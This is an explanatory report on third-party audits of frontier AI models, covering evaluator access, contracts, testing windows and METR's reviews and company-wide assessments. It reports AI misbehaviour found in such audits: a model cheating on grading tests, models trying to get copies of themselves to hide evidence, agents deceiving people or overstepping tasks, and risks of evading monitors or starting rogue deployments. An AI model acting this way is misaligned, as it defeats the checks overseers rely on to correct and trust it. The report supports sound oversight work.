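# Third-party audits of frontier AI systems: differences in scope, access, duration and reporting, and proposals for common standards

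## What a third-party audit of a frontier AI system involves

In a third-party audit of a frontier AI system, an outside evaluator examines a developer's models, safeguards or safety claims. The developer is the company that trains the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The evaluator may be a nonprofit, a commercial firm or a government institute. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines them as models whose results on a broad set of capability tests are at most one year behind the best.

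Developers bring in outside auditors partly because the company that tests a model also wants to sell it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their checks or sign off early to meet a launch date. Much of the evidence is also confidential, sometimes for good reason (a detailed account of how a model could help someone build a weapon is itself dangerous), so customers, insurers and legislators cannot judge a model's safety just by reading what the company publishes. Outside testing by the British and American government institutes has also found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. It is much harder for outsiders to know how often such tests find nothing, or find problems that the developer does not fix.

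Even a well-run test supports only a narrow conclusion. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of human control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results apply much beyond the test's settings. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, and may then behave differently. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a nonprofit research group, still considers evaluation results some of the best evidence the industry has about its models' safety.

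### Four activities under one name

The most common kind of audit is a test of a model. One example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the data company Scale AI built with the US government's testing centre. The answers could serve harmless or harmful ends, and Scale keeps the questions private so that no model can learn them in advance. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test. The best model answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly, which is a measure of capability. Scale also measured behaviour, which the field calls "propensity", and found that models answered most of the questions they had themselves flagged as potentially dangerous.

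Outsiders may instead check a developer's claim about its own experiments. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) anyone can download, OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain it to be dangerous in biology or hacking. OpenAI explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it ran this worst-case retraining itself because few outside groups have the infrastructure. It then spent several weeks sharing methods and results with outside reviewers, changed its procedure in response to some of their recommendations, and published its reasons for declining others. Because OpenAI ran the experiments, the reviewers could find faults in its reasoning but had to rely on its data.

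A review of a risk report is broader because it assesses the developer's whole argument that some danger is low. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It examined the company's methodology, evaluation results, information about deployment and descriptions of safeguards.

An assessment of the whole company also covers how well it guards its model weights, how it uses unreleased models internally and who can stop a launch. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture.

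They also define evaluation, verification and audit. Evaluation is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Verification is confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. If a model solves 40 of 100 hacking tasks, measuring that is evaluation, and confirming that the developer's published score of 40 is correct is verification. An auditor would also check whether the developer, given such a score, took the precautions that its own policy or the law requires.

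Brundage and colleagues define "frontier AI auditing" strictly, as evaluation against standards combined with verification of claims, based on deep, secure access to non-public information. They write that auditing of this kind does not yet exist, though they also count METR's review of the sabotage report among the first audits at the lowest of their four proposed assurance levels, which are grades of confidence in an audit's findings. In common use, "auditing" covers all four activities. Verification is the rarest element, partly because, according to Brundage and colleagues, developers' claims about their safeguards are often too vague for anyone to confirm or refute.

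### The evaluators

A few dozen organisations worldwide work in this field, according to an estimate that Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom gave NPR. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is best known for measuring how long a task a model can complete on its own. Apollo Research, which Brundage and colleagues listed as a nonprofit in January 2026, looks for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. Transluce is also a nonprofit, as is SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of biology. Commercial evaluators include Irregular, which tests models' hacking skills, and the British AI company Faculty. The consultancy Accenture joined them in September 2026, when Anthropic announced that Accenture staff would carry out an embedded assessment, working inside Anthropic with access much like an employee's.

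Two government bodies matter most. The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until early 2025, tests frontier models before release by agreement with their developers. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, by October 2026, CAISSI. The added "S" stands for "super", in line with an executive order that tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its role is to be the industry's main government contact for testing, make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations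 of capabilities that may threaten national security.

The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that CAISI does this on $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and that it had stopped publishing its research. The claim about publishing needs some qualification, since NIST lists an entry on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, and guidance on handling incidents from the autumn. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but had not made it public when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

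The practice is only a few years old. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she thought a neutral outside body should develop tests for dangerous capabilities, and founded ARC Evals within the Alignment Research Center, as TIME recounted in March 2024. ARC Evals tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. The team's first concern was whether a model could earn money, acquire computing power and make copies of itself. In December 2023 ARC Evals became independent as METR. Governments followed in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release. That November the US institute and its British counterpart released their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Google DeepMind,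 Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with the US body in May 2026, as ExecutiveGov reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

### What an evaluator can see

Evaluators describe their access by how much they can examine beyond a model's answers. The first three kinds in the table are cumulative, so white-box access includes the two above it. Brundage and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for a separate kind that can accompany any of these.

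| Kind of access | What the evaluator can reach | Example of what an evaluator can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to questions and tasks | Whether the model can solve a given set of hacking tasks |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals, such as the probabilities of possible next words, or the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers | Whether a low score reflects inability or deliberate underperformance |
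| White-box | The weights and the activity inside the network | Whether the network registers that it is in a test, even if its written reasoning does not mention it |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, documents, logs, staff, specially prepared versions of the model | Whether the test questions were already in the training data |

Specially prepared versions matter because when a public model refuses a request for help with a pathogen, the evaluator can't tell whether it could have helped. Testing a version without safeguards, such as refusals and filters, lets the evaluator find out. OpenAI says that organisations testing for biological and hacking risks worked with models both with and without safeguards.

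Most outside work remains black-box. Accounts differ on how much access evaluators have to the chain of thought. OpenAI says that several organisations had direct access to it, and that reading it let them spot deliberate underperformance and scheming they might otherwise have missed. Brundage and colleagues, writing two months later, describe such access as rare and limited, in some cases to a fixed set of examples rather than the reasoning behind every answer. Both accounts can be right, because a few trusted evaluators may have access that others lack.

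### A pre-release test from contract to publication

An audit starts with an agreement, which largely determines what the evaluator can report. OpenAI requires evaluators to sign non-disclosure agreements and has published illustrative excerpts from its contracts. Under one excerpt, an evaluator may use its work for non-commercial research and publication if it first submits the text to OpenAI and gets written approval. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model, version or snapshot not publicly available on the proposed publication date. On a strict reading, findings about an early version that is never released stay confidential after the launch, unless OpenAI agrees otherwise. Another excerpt makes the contract's terms confidential too, so an evaluator bound by it could not freely disclose what it had agreed to. Under a third, the duty of secrecy ends after two years, except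 for trade secrets, but models are replaced within months.

The agreement also covers payment. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in free use of its models, though some decline. OpenAI says that payment never depends on the result.

The next step is to choose the questions, which sets the audit's scope. OpenAI describes its independent evaluations as open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods. The developer still has considerable influence over the scope because it decides whom to invite, and most evaluators specialise. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous work, scheming and deception, laboratory planning, and hacking. Brundage and colleagues find that outside work is similarly concentrated across the industry, and that little of it examines whether a company's monitoring would catch a user who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking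 pieces across several accounts.

The developer then delivers a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. By default, OpenAI gives evaluators models that are close to public release. It grants more access (a version with safeguards off, the chain of thought, selected internal results) where it accepts that the evaluation needs it. If the developer keeps the evaluators' questions and trains on them, later models may score well simply because the test was in their training data. OpenAI offers to retain no data "where needed", but Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to guarantee that they will not train on evaluation data.

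How long testing lasts depends on how far ahead of launch the evaluator receives a working model. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outside groups often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days for Astra, OpenAI's 2026 flagship model, and cut the scope of its work to fit, but received four. AEF-1, a standard of minimum conditions that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Technical problems shorten the useful time further. Brundage and colleagues list tight query limits, faults that appear only after hours of running, and mid-test model updates that invalidate earlier results.

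The evaluator sends its draft findings to the developer for review. OpenAI says it checks them for confidentiality and factual accuracy. This review can catch mistakes, because evaluators often know less than the company about how a model was set up. But if its written approval is required, the developer can also withhold consent. One partial remedy is to let the evaluator read the full text and comment publicly on the cuts. METR has done this for one safety document, reading the unredacted version and telling readers whether the redactions were reasonable.

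The developer may summarise an outside evaluation in the model's system card, a report on its tests and safeguards. The evaluator may also publish its own account, as METR and Irregular did for GPT-5 and Apollo Research did for OpenAI's o1. Often only the developer's summary is public. Google DeepMind frequently mentions outside assessment without naming the assessors, according to Brundage and colleagues, so readers cannot ask them about their methods. Companies also keep changing their models after release, often without giving evaluators early access to the new version, so published findings can be out of date within weeks.

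## What published model evaluations disclose about their scope, access and duration

Most public information about outside model evaluations comes from evaluators' reports and short passages in developers' system cards. METR has published the longest series of reports. Its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 from March 2023 to September 2026. METR labels 12 of them "Partnership", all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and three "No company involvement". It takes no payment for the work, though companies have given it free use of their models. Nine of the reports date from 2025 and only two from 2026, when METR put more of its effort into reviewing companies' own risk reports. The latest, published on 22 September 2026 according to METR's *Updates*, summarizes a pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

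The table below compares seven evaluations. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the American and British government institutes were then called, jointly tested OpenAI's o1. The GPT-4.5 system card (OpenAI, 2025) describes two evaluations, one by METR and one by Apollo Research. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) and *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) cover two models whose weights the Chinese company DeepSeek had published. The last two entries are METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and its summary of its work on GPT-5.6 Sol. "Not stated" means that the passage on the evaluation's setup does not include the information. "None to see" marks models that do not reason in writing before they answer.

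| Model and date | Evaluator | Risks tested | Versions supplied | Chain of thought seen | Safeguards-off version | Time | Who approved the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | US AISI and UK AISI | Hacking, biology, software and AI development | One pre-release version | Not stated | Partly: it lacked the full set of public safeguards | Not stated ("limited period") | Not stated |
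| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR, in OpenAI's system card | Autonomous work, AI research | One earlier checkpoint | None to see | Not stated | 7 days | OpenAI, as publisher |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Apollo Research, in the same system card | Scheming | Not stated | None to see | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI, as publisher |
| DeepSeek-V3, February 2025 | METR | Autonomous work, AI research | Public model | None to see | No | Not stated | No company involved |
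| DeepSeek-R1, March 2025 | METR | Autonomous work, AI research | Public model | Yes | No | Under a week of adapting the test set-up | No company involved |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Automated AI research, rogue replication | An early and a final checkpoint | Yes, in a sample | Not stated | Two weeks | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Software and AI research ability | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | Yes | Apparently ("railfree") | Not stated | OpenAI |

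Excluding the columns that identify the model and the evaluator, the table has 42 cells, and ten of them read "not stated". Four of the ten concern time and three concern safeguards. All five evaluations that involved a developer have at least one gap. The only complete row is for DeepSeek-R1, which METR evaluated without the developer's involvement.

An evaluator may have had access that its report does not mention. Apollo, for example, may well have had a version of GPT-4.5 without safeguards. But readers need to know whether the tested model had safeguards, because they can affect the results. METR's tasks include hacking exercises, and if GPT-5.1-Codex-Max declined some of them, its score would understate what it can do.

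### What OpenAI gave METR

METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol describes unusually broad access for a pre-release test. OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, whose name suggests it lacked the usual refusals or filters. METR could read the raw chain of thought. It also received updated answers to a questionnaire from its earlier company-wide assessment and a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding harness.

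Even with this access, METR did not obtain a reliable measurement. It caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its interim submissions that revealed information about the grading tests, and in another it extracted source code that revealed the answer. METR's estimate of the length of task the model can complete half the time ranged from about 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it counted the cheating, and it considered none of these figures robust. METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

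OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents, including some in which a model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught such behaviour and that OpenAI had shared it. But it worried that if later models show less misbehaviour, this might only be because they have learned to evade the monitoring. METR wrote that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot rule this out, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

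The questionnaire grew out of METR's work on GPT-5 in the summer of 2025. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" of questions for OpenAI, whose answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published a summary of the answers. OpenAI stated that:

- it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities;
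- it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its chain of thought;
- it had shared any techniques or internal tools known to improve the model's performance drastically;
- it did not rely on the model for critical safety work inside the company.

METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. That is a weakness, because METR's case that the model was not hiding its abilities depended partly on them. Still, the checklist commits the developer to specific answers about things outsiders cannot observe by querying a model. If an answer later proved false, METR would know which conclusions to withdraw.

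A table that records only whether an evaluator had access to the chain of thought also omits how much of it the evaluator examined and on what terms. METR examined 81 GPT-5.1-Codex-Max transcripts with visible reasoning. It read 30 by hand and screened the other 51 with an automated monitor, which flagged seven for signs of deliberate underperformance. METR reviewed those seven by hand and dismissed them all. The monitor could have missed some cases, since it had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier trial. METR had not yet examined the reasoning in all the runs behind its headline measurement, but said it hoped to do so in future evaluations. OpenAI had supplied the visible reasoning through a connection without zero data retention. An evaluator might hesitate to use secret test questions on those terms, though METR does not say whether this limited its sample.

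METR also narrowed the risks it covered. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, it asked whether AI could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, and whether a model could acquire and keep the resources to run independently of humans, which METR calls rogue replication. It did not assess the model's alignment, its use in biological or chemical weapons, or its ability to persuade. It also left out general sabotage of the developer by its own model, which it had assessed for GPT-5. METR said it had found it harder to decide which kinds of sabotage to cover, and that a convincing assessment might need much deeper collaboration with the developer. So readers can't tell from the two reports whether the risk of general sabotage rose or fell.

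### The right to approve the text

METR opens both its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol reports with a "note on independence". It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. In a footnote, METR describes an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the text for confidential information and intellectual property, not to approve conclusions about safety. METR says it changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result of the review. It could freely publish anything based only on public information or access.

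METR also warns in the footnote that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. It therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight" or as accountability that the public can rely on. Few evaluators describe the limits of their own independence so plainly. Because OpenAI had this right, METR's conclusions were protected only by an informal understanding, which a different legal team could have interpreted differently.

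Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions from the GPT-5 report in reply to a question on the forum LessWrong. They covered details and exact wording of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context for an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on 1 August 2025. He said that none affected METR's conclusions or tone.

The other cut was in METR's review of gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI had retrained to see how dangerous it could become. METR had compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft to show how the company had responded to a request for clear danger thresholds. OpenAI considered drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison. The cut didn't change METR's conclusions, but it left readers with less evidence of how OpenAI had responded to the request.

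The government institutes that evaluated o1 shared initial findings with OpenAI before release, but they do not state in their report whether OpenAI could alter or approve the published text. They state that nobody should take their results as an indication that the model was safe or fit for release.

### The deliberately narrow gpt-oss review

From the start, OpenAI limited the scope of the gpt-oss review. Recommendations had to propose additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, relate to catastrophic risk, and be feasible for OpenAI within 14 business days using data it could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines had also allowed recommendations on safeguards. OpenAI did not ask METR whether it should release the weights, and METR did not assess the model's overall abilities.

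The reviewers started with an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a detailed description of the retraining data, and test transcripts from o4-mini, an OpenAI model that had already been retrained the same way. They then met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions. OpenAI considered the reviewers' recommendations before running its experiments on gpt-oss, so their advice could still change the method.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a biology test in which a model has to find errors in laboratory protocols. ProtocolQA was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 did not already beat the expert baseline. Its result therefore seemed especially important in deciding whether a model would count as "High" capability, the danger level at issue in the review. METR asked for additional checks on it. An earlier version of the test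 turned out to overestimate performance, and OpenAI reran all its models on a corrected one.

OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while the categories in METR's tally add up to eight. The difference may come from one recommendation that METR classed as partly addressed. METR had asked for clear criteria for the "High" level, and OpenAI replied that it decides through a "holistic process". When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risk, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them.

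METR helped to improve the test without learning what result would have led OpenAI to classify the model as "High". The narrow scope had practical benefits. METR judged that OpenAI had implemented five of the six urgent recommendations, and it could check most of them against a published paper. But the review does little to support broader claims about the release. OpenAI's definition of the threat left out a case that METR thought worth mentioning, in which a better-resourced biology start-up does major retraining and publishes the new weights for others to build on.

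### Evaluations without the developer

METR tested DeepSeek's V3 and R1 using copies hosted by other companies, and it needed no permission from DeepSeek to run the tests or publish the results. METR could read R1's chain of thought, and found that it was long and repetitive and sometimes included invented output from a tool the model had never called. METR also published a selection of full transcripts from both models.

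This independence also let METR check whether DeepSeek's published score for V3 on GPQA, a public question set, had been inflated by test questions in the training data. METR gave V3 the original questions, paraphrased versions and 18 questions that GPQA's creators had never released. If V3 had memorised the answers, it should have done worse on the new material. It did about as well on the paraphrases as on the originals and around 10% better on the unreleased questions, though 18 questions is a small sample. The test needed no confidential data and no help from DeepSeek.

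The lack of contact with DeepSeek caused METR other problems. DeepSeek had not specified how its own hosted version of V3 handles calls to software tools, so METR had the model write its commands as marked blocks of text. METR discarded about 3% of R1 runs, which had timed out because of the hosting companies' unstable connections. METR had no assurances about the models' training, and it did not try to verify that either model was showing its full abilities.

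METR found no strong evidence that DeepSeek's V3 or R1 could carry out cyberattacks, copy itself, or do general autonomous tasks better than a human expert who spends more than half an hour on them. It cautioned that it had put only basic effort into elicitation for V3 and moderate effort for R1, where elicitation means adapting the harness and prompts so that a model performs at its best. Changing the harness had significantly improved V3's results, and less than a week of adjustments had noticeably improved R1's on practice tasks. DeepSeek had set no deadline, so METR itself chose to limit the effort. Evaluators are short of staff and time as well as access, so a longer window from a developer would not always lead to a longer evaluation.

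### Days of access and days of work

METR writes that its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took two weeks, but according to its published log of dates, little of that time went into testing the final model. OpenAI gave METR an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November, and confirmed on 11 November that the second was final. On 12 November, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR collected nearly all the results in the report after that notice. It sent OpenAI a preliminary version for review on 14 November and published the report on 19 November. METR may have added results in the last five days, but the preliminary version could have included at most a few days of work on the corrected model.

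Few other evaluators publish such a log. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the testing times stated in system cards and evaluators' reports. Miclchen used Claude for the research and spot-checked the results. The next table uses this collection for the models that neither METR's log nor the GPT-4.5 system card covers.

| Model and date of release | Evaluator | Stated time before release |
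|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days, and 12 for the smaller o1-mini |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in a single week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
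| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | A one-week window with at least 2–3 days of attack testing |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | A one-week window |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

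Whether testing time has shrunk depends on which model is the starting point. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its launch, but did not state how long any of them could use the model. GPT-4 is therefore weak evidence that testing time fell from months to days. GPT-4o is a slightly better comparison, because outside testers had versions of it about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024. However, they were probing for weaknesses while OpenAI trained the model, which is a different job from running a fixed set of tests on a nearly finished one.

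Changes in evaluation time differed between pairs of evaluators and developers. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six or seven days in late 2024 and early 2025 to about two weeks for o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models rose from under a week to eight days, then fell to three working days. Anthropic described the arrangement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround". Every time in the table for 2026 is eight days or less, but this is limited evidence because the table has only three entries for that year and METR's summary for GPT-5.6 Sol includes no time.

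The figures also mix calendar days with working days. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5, from 2 to 9 April 2026, included six weekdays. The UK institute's three days with Claude Opus 4.6 were all working days, so the gap between the two is smaller than it looks. OpenAI's and METR's figures for o3 differ by about a week, perhaps because the two organizations counted from different starting points. All the times in the table are shorter than the 20 business days that the AEF-1 standard describes as often necessary.

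Apollo Research had little time to test Claude Opus 4.6 and decided not to give a formal assessment. It received a first checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that its actual testing window was shorter than those dates imply. It expected that developing the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time.

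Even when an evaluator finishes, the result may be hard to interpret. After six days with o1-preview, METR found that the model did not outperform the best public model it had tested, but METR could not confidently put an upper limit on o1-preview's abilities. The government institutes had a similar difficulty with the later o1. Their early version made errors in calling tools and formatting its output, so they ran practice tasks and adjusted their prompts before running the full tests. Some issues remained, so they made more repairs and ran everything again. The institutes expected users to find ways to improve the model's performance, and wrote that a longer evaluation with more resources would allow clearer conclusions.

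Testing after release removes this deadline. The evaluator can study the version that people use, whereas METR's GPT-4.5 results came from an earlier checkpoint. The institutes recommended watching how a deployed model performs under realistic conditions. But testing after release cannot inform the decision to release, and developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded.

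### Missing audits and refused requests

The share of audits that lead to a published report is unknown. METR names xAI among the companies that have given it access, but its list of evaluation reports includes no xAI model. METR also uses such access for research and engineering, so it may never have evaluated an xAI model, or it may have kept an evaluation private. Outsiders cannot tell which. miclchen's data on testing time are also incomplete because they leave out every model whose testing time was not disclosed. Those models may have had more or less time than the ones included.

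Refusals are even harder to find, because evaluators usually list what they received and rarely what they requested. The gpt-oss review is a partial exception, in which METR asked for three pieces of information and counted one of the requests as met. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max log, METR records that OpenAI answered "the most critical portions" of the checklist on 10 November, five days after receiving it, but does not say whether OpenAI answered the remaining questions.

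Readers may have no way to tell that findings were removed from a report. METR was able to disclose the cut to its gpt-oss review, and Sato was able to describe the redactions from the GPT-5 report. But an evaluator that had to remove an important conclusion under the secrecy terms in OpenAI's contract excerpts might not be free to say so.

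## Company-wide assessments and incident investigations

Some audits examine how a company uses and controls its models, not just what one model can do. Since October 2025, METR has assessed the use of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) inside four companies, reviewed Anthropic's own reports on the risks of its models, and investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR often saw more evidence than in a typical pre-release test, but the companies still decided much of what it could examine and publish.

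### One procedure for four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR asked whether agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published the report in May. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR researchers Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra led the work.

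Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chain of thought. Each also answered questions about non-public matters, such as what those models could do, how staff used and monitored agents, and how fast the company's research was progressing. METR then wrote a private report for each company. After each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report.

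The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. By contrast, METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

But the companies still controlled the evidence. They could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. A company could also leave the pilot without METR telling anyone, provided it hadn't yet approved any of its information for publication, so readers can't know whether the four named companies were the only ones that started. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists Amazon among METR's partners in pilot projects on frontier risk. That may have been separate work, but readers can't check.

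METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This is an improvement on reports where readers cannot tell whether a company removed a finding. However, METR decided for itself what counted as important, and it said that companies had removed several interesting details supporting its main claims without the report noting it. The statement helps readers judge whether the redactions undermine METR's conclusions, but it is much less useful for other questions, such as which company monitors its agents worst.

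METR also acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with the companies had affected the report. It objected to redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons, and it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

### Means, motive and opportunity

METR sorted its evidence by whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity for a rogue deployment. To assess means, it used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. The agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

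To assess motive, METR collected 44 incidents in which agents had overstepped their tasks, deceived people, or both. On the hardest evaluation tasks, 16% of successful runs involved cheating, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The evidence for a motive therefore mostly shows that agents will break rules to complete a task or appear to complete it.

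As for opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. In a separate red-teaming exercise on monitoring, METR placed one staff member with Anthropic for three weeks. Later, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks red-teaming OpenAI's monitoring system.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

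The reassuring half of that conclusion depends partly on what the companies told METR. Monitoring works better if a model must write out its reasoning to do difficult tasks, because a monitor can then read its plans. METR had technical information indicating that each company's best model could not carry out long chains of reasoning without its chain of thought. It also measured models' performance on four benchmarks without written reasoning. But a model's written reasoning could still mislead a monitor if the company had trained it to look legible. The companies stated that they had not intentionally done this.

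METR's focus on rogue deployments also left out indirect ways of undermining human control. For example, an agent might bias the safety research its users asked for, or give managers slanted advice. Such an agent would be running with permission, so it would not meet METR's definition, however much harm it did.

### How comparable the four companies are

The common procedure gave METR similar access at all four companies over the same month, which is more consistent than the pre-release tests. But METR did not publish a comparison of the companies and tried to avoid inviting one. Its summary gives a single conclusion about internal agents in general. 80,000 Hours reported that agents had the means, motive and opportunity "at all four companies studied", omitting METR's qualifier "plausibly".

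Comparing the companies would have been difficult anyway, because they described their use of AI in different terms. Secure AI Now quotes Google as reporting that it used AI assistance in "almost all work that involves writing code", while OpenAI reported that such assistance was "embedded in day-to-day R&D workflows", without indicating what share of the work involved it. METR also had evidence about Anthropic from the red-teaming exercise, but no equivalent for the other three companies.

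Some of the 44 incidents came from companies' private reports to METR, so a company that monitors its agents closely and reports what it finds will add more incidents to the count than one that does neither. A ranking by incidents could therefore put the most careful company last.

Comparisons over time may be easier. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, independent of model launches. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, which contains METR's October 2026 proposal for deeper assessments, lists a second exercise that ran from August to October 2026. If METR asks a company the same questions each time, it can at least show whether that company's answers have changed.

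### Reviewing Anthropic's case for safety

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. The table gives Anthropic's own risk rating in each case.

| METR's review | What METR reviewed | Risk according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low but not negligible |
| 12 March 2026 | Report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
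| 8 May 2026 | Section on automated research and development, February 2026 report | Very low |
| 20 October 2026 | Section on misalignment in high-stakes settings, August 2026 report | Low |
| 5 November 2026 | Section on automated research and development, August 2026 report | Low |

The August ratings come from ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published the day after the report. According to the commentary, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". It kept its automated research rating at "low", but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had become too easy for the models. METR had described the February claim about automated research as "very low", so the two accounts disagree about whether that rating changed.

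For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts from Anthropic. For the Opus 4.6 review, METR (2026) had an unredacted version of the report, the system card, and outside research. It also used preliminary results from several unreleased evaluations and its own measurement of the model's time horizon (the length of task the model can complete half the time). METR had not made that measurement for the review, but it provided some evidence about the model that did not come from Anthropic.

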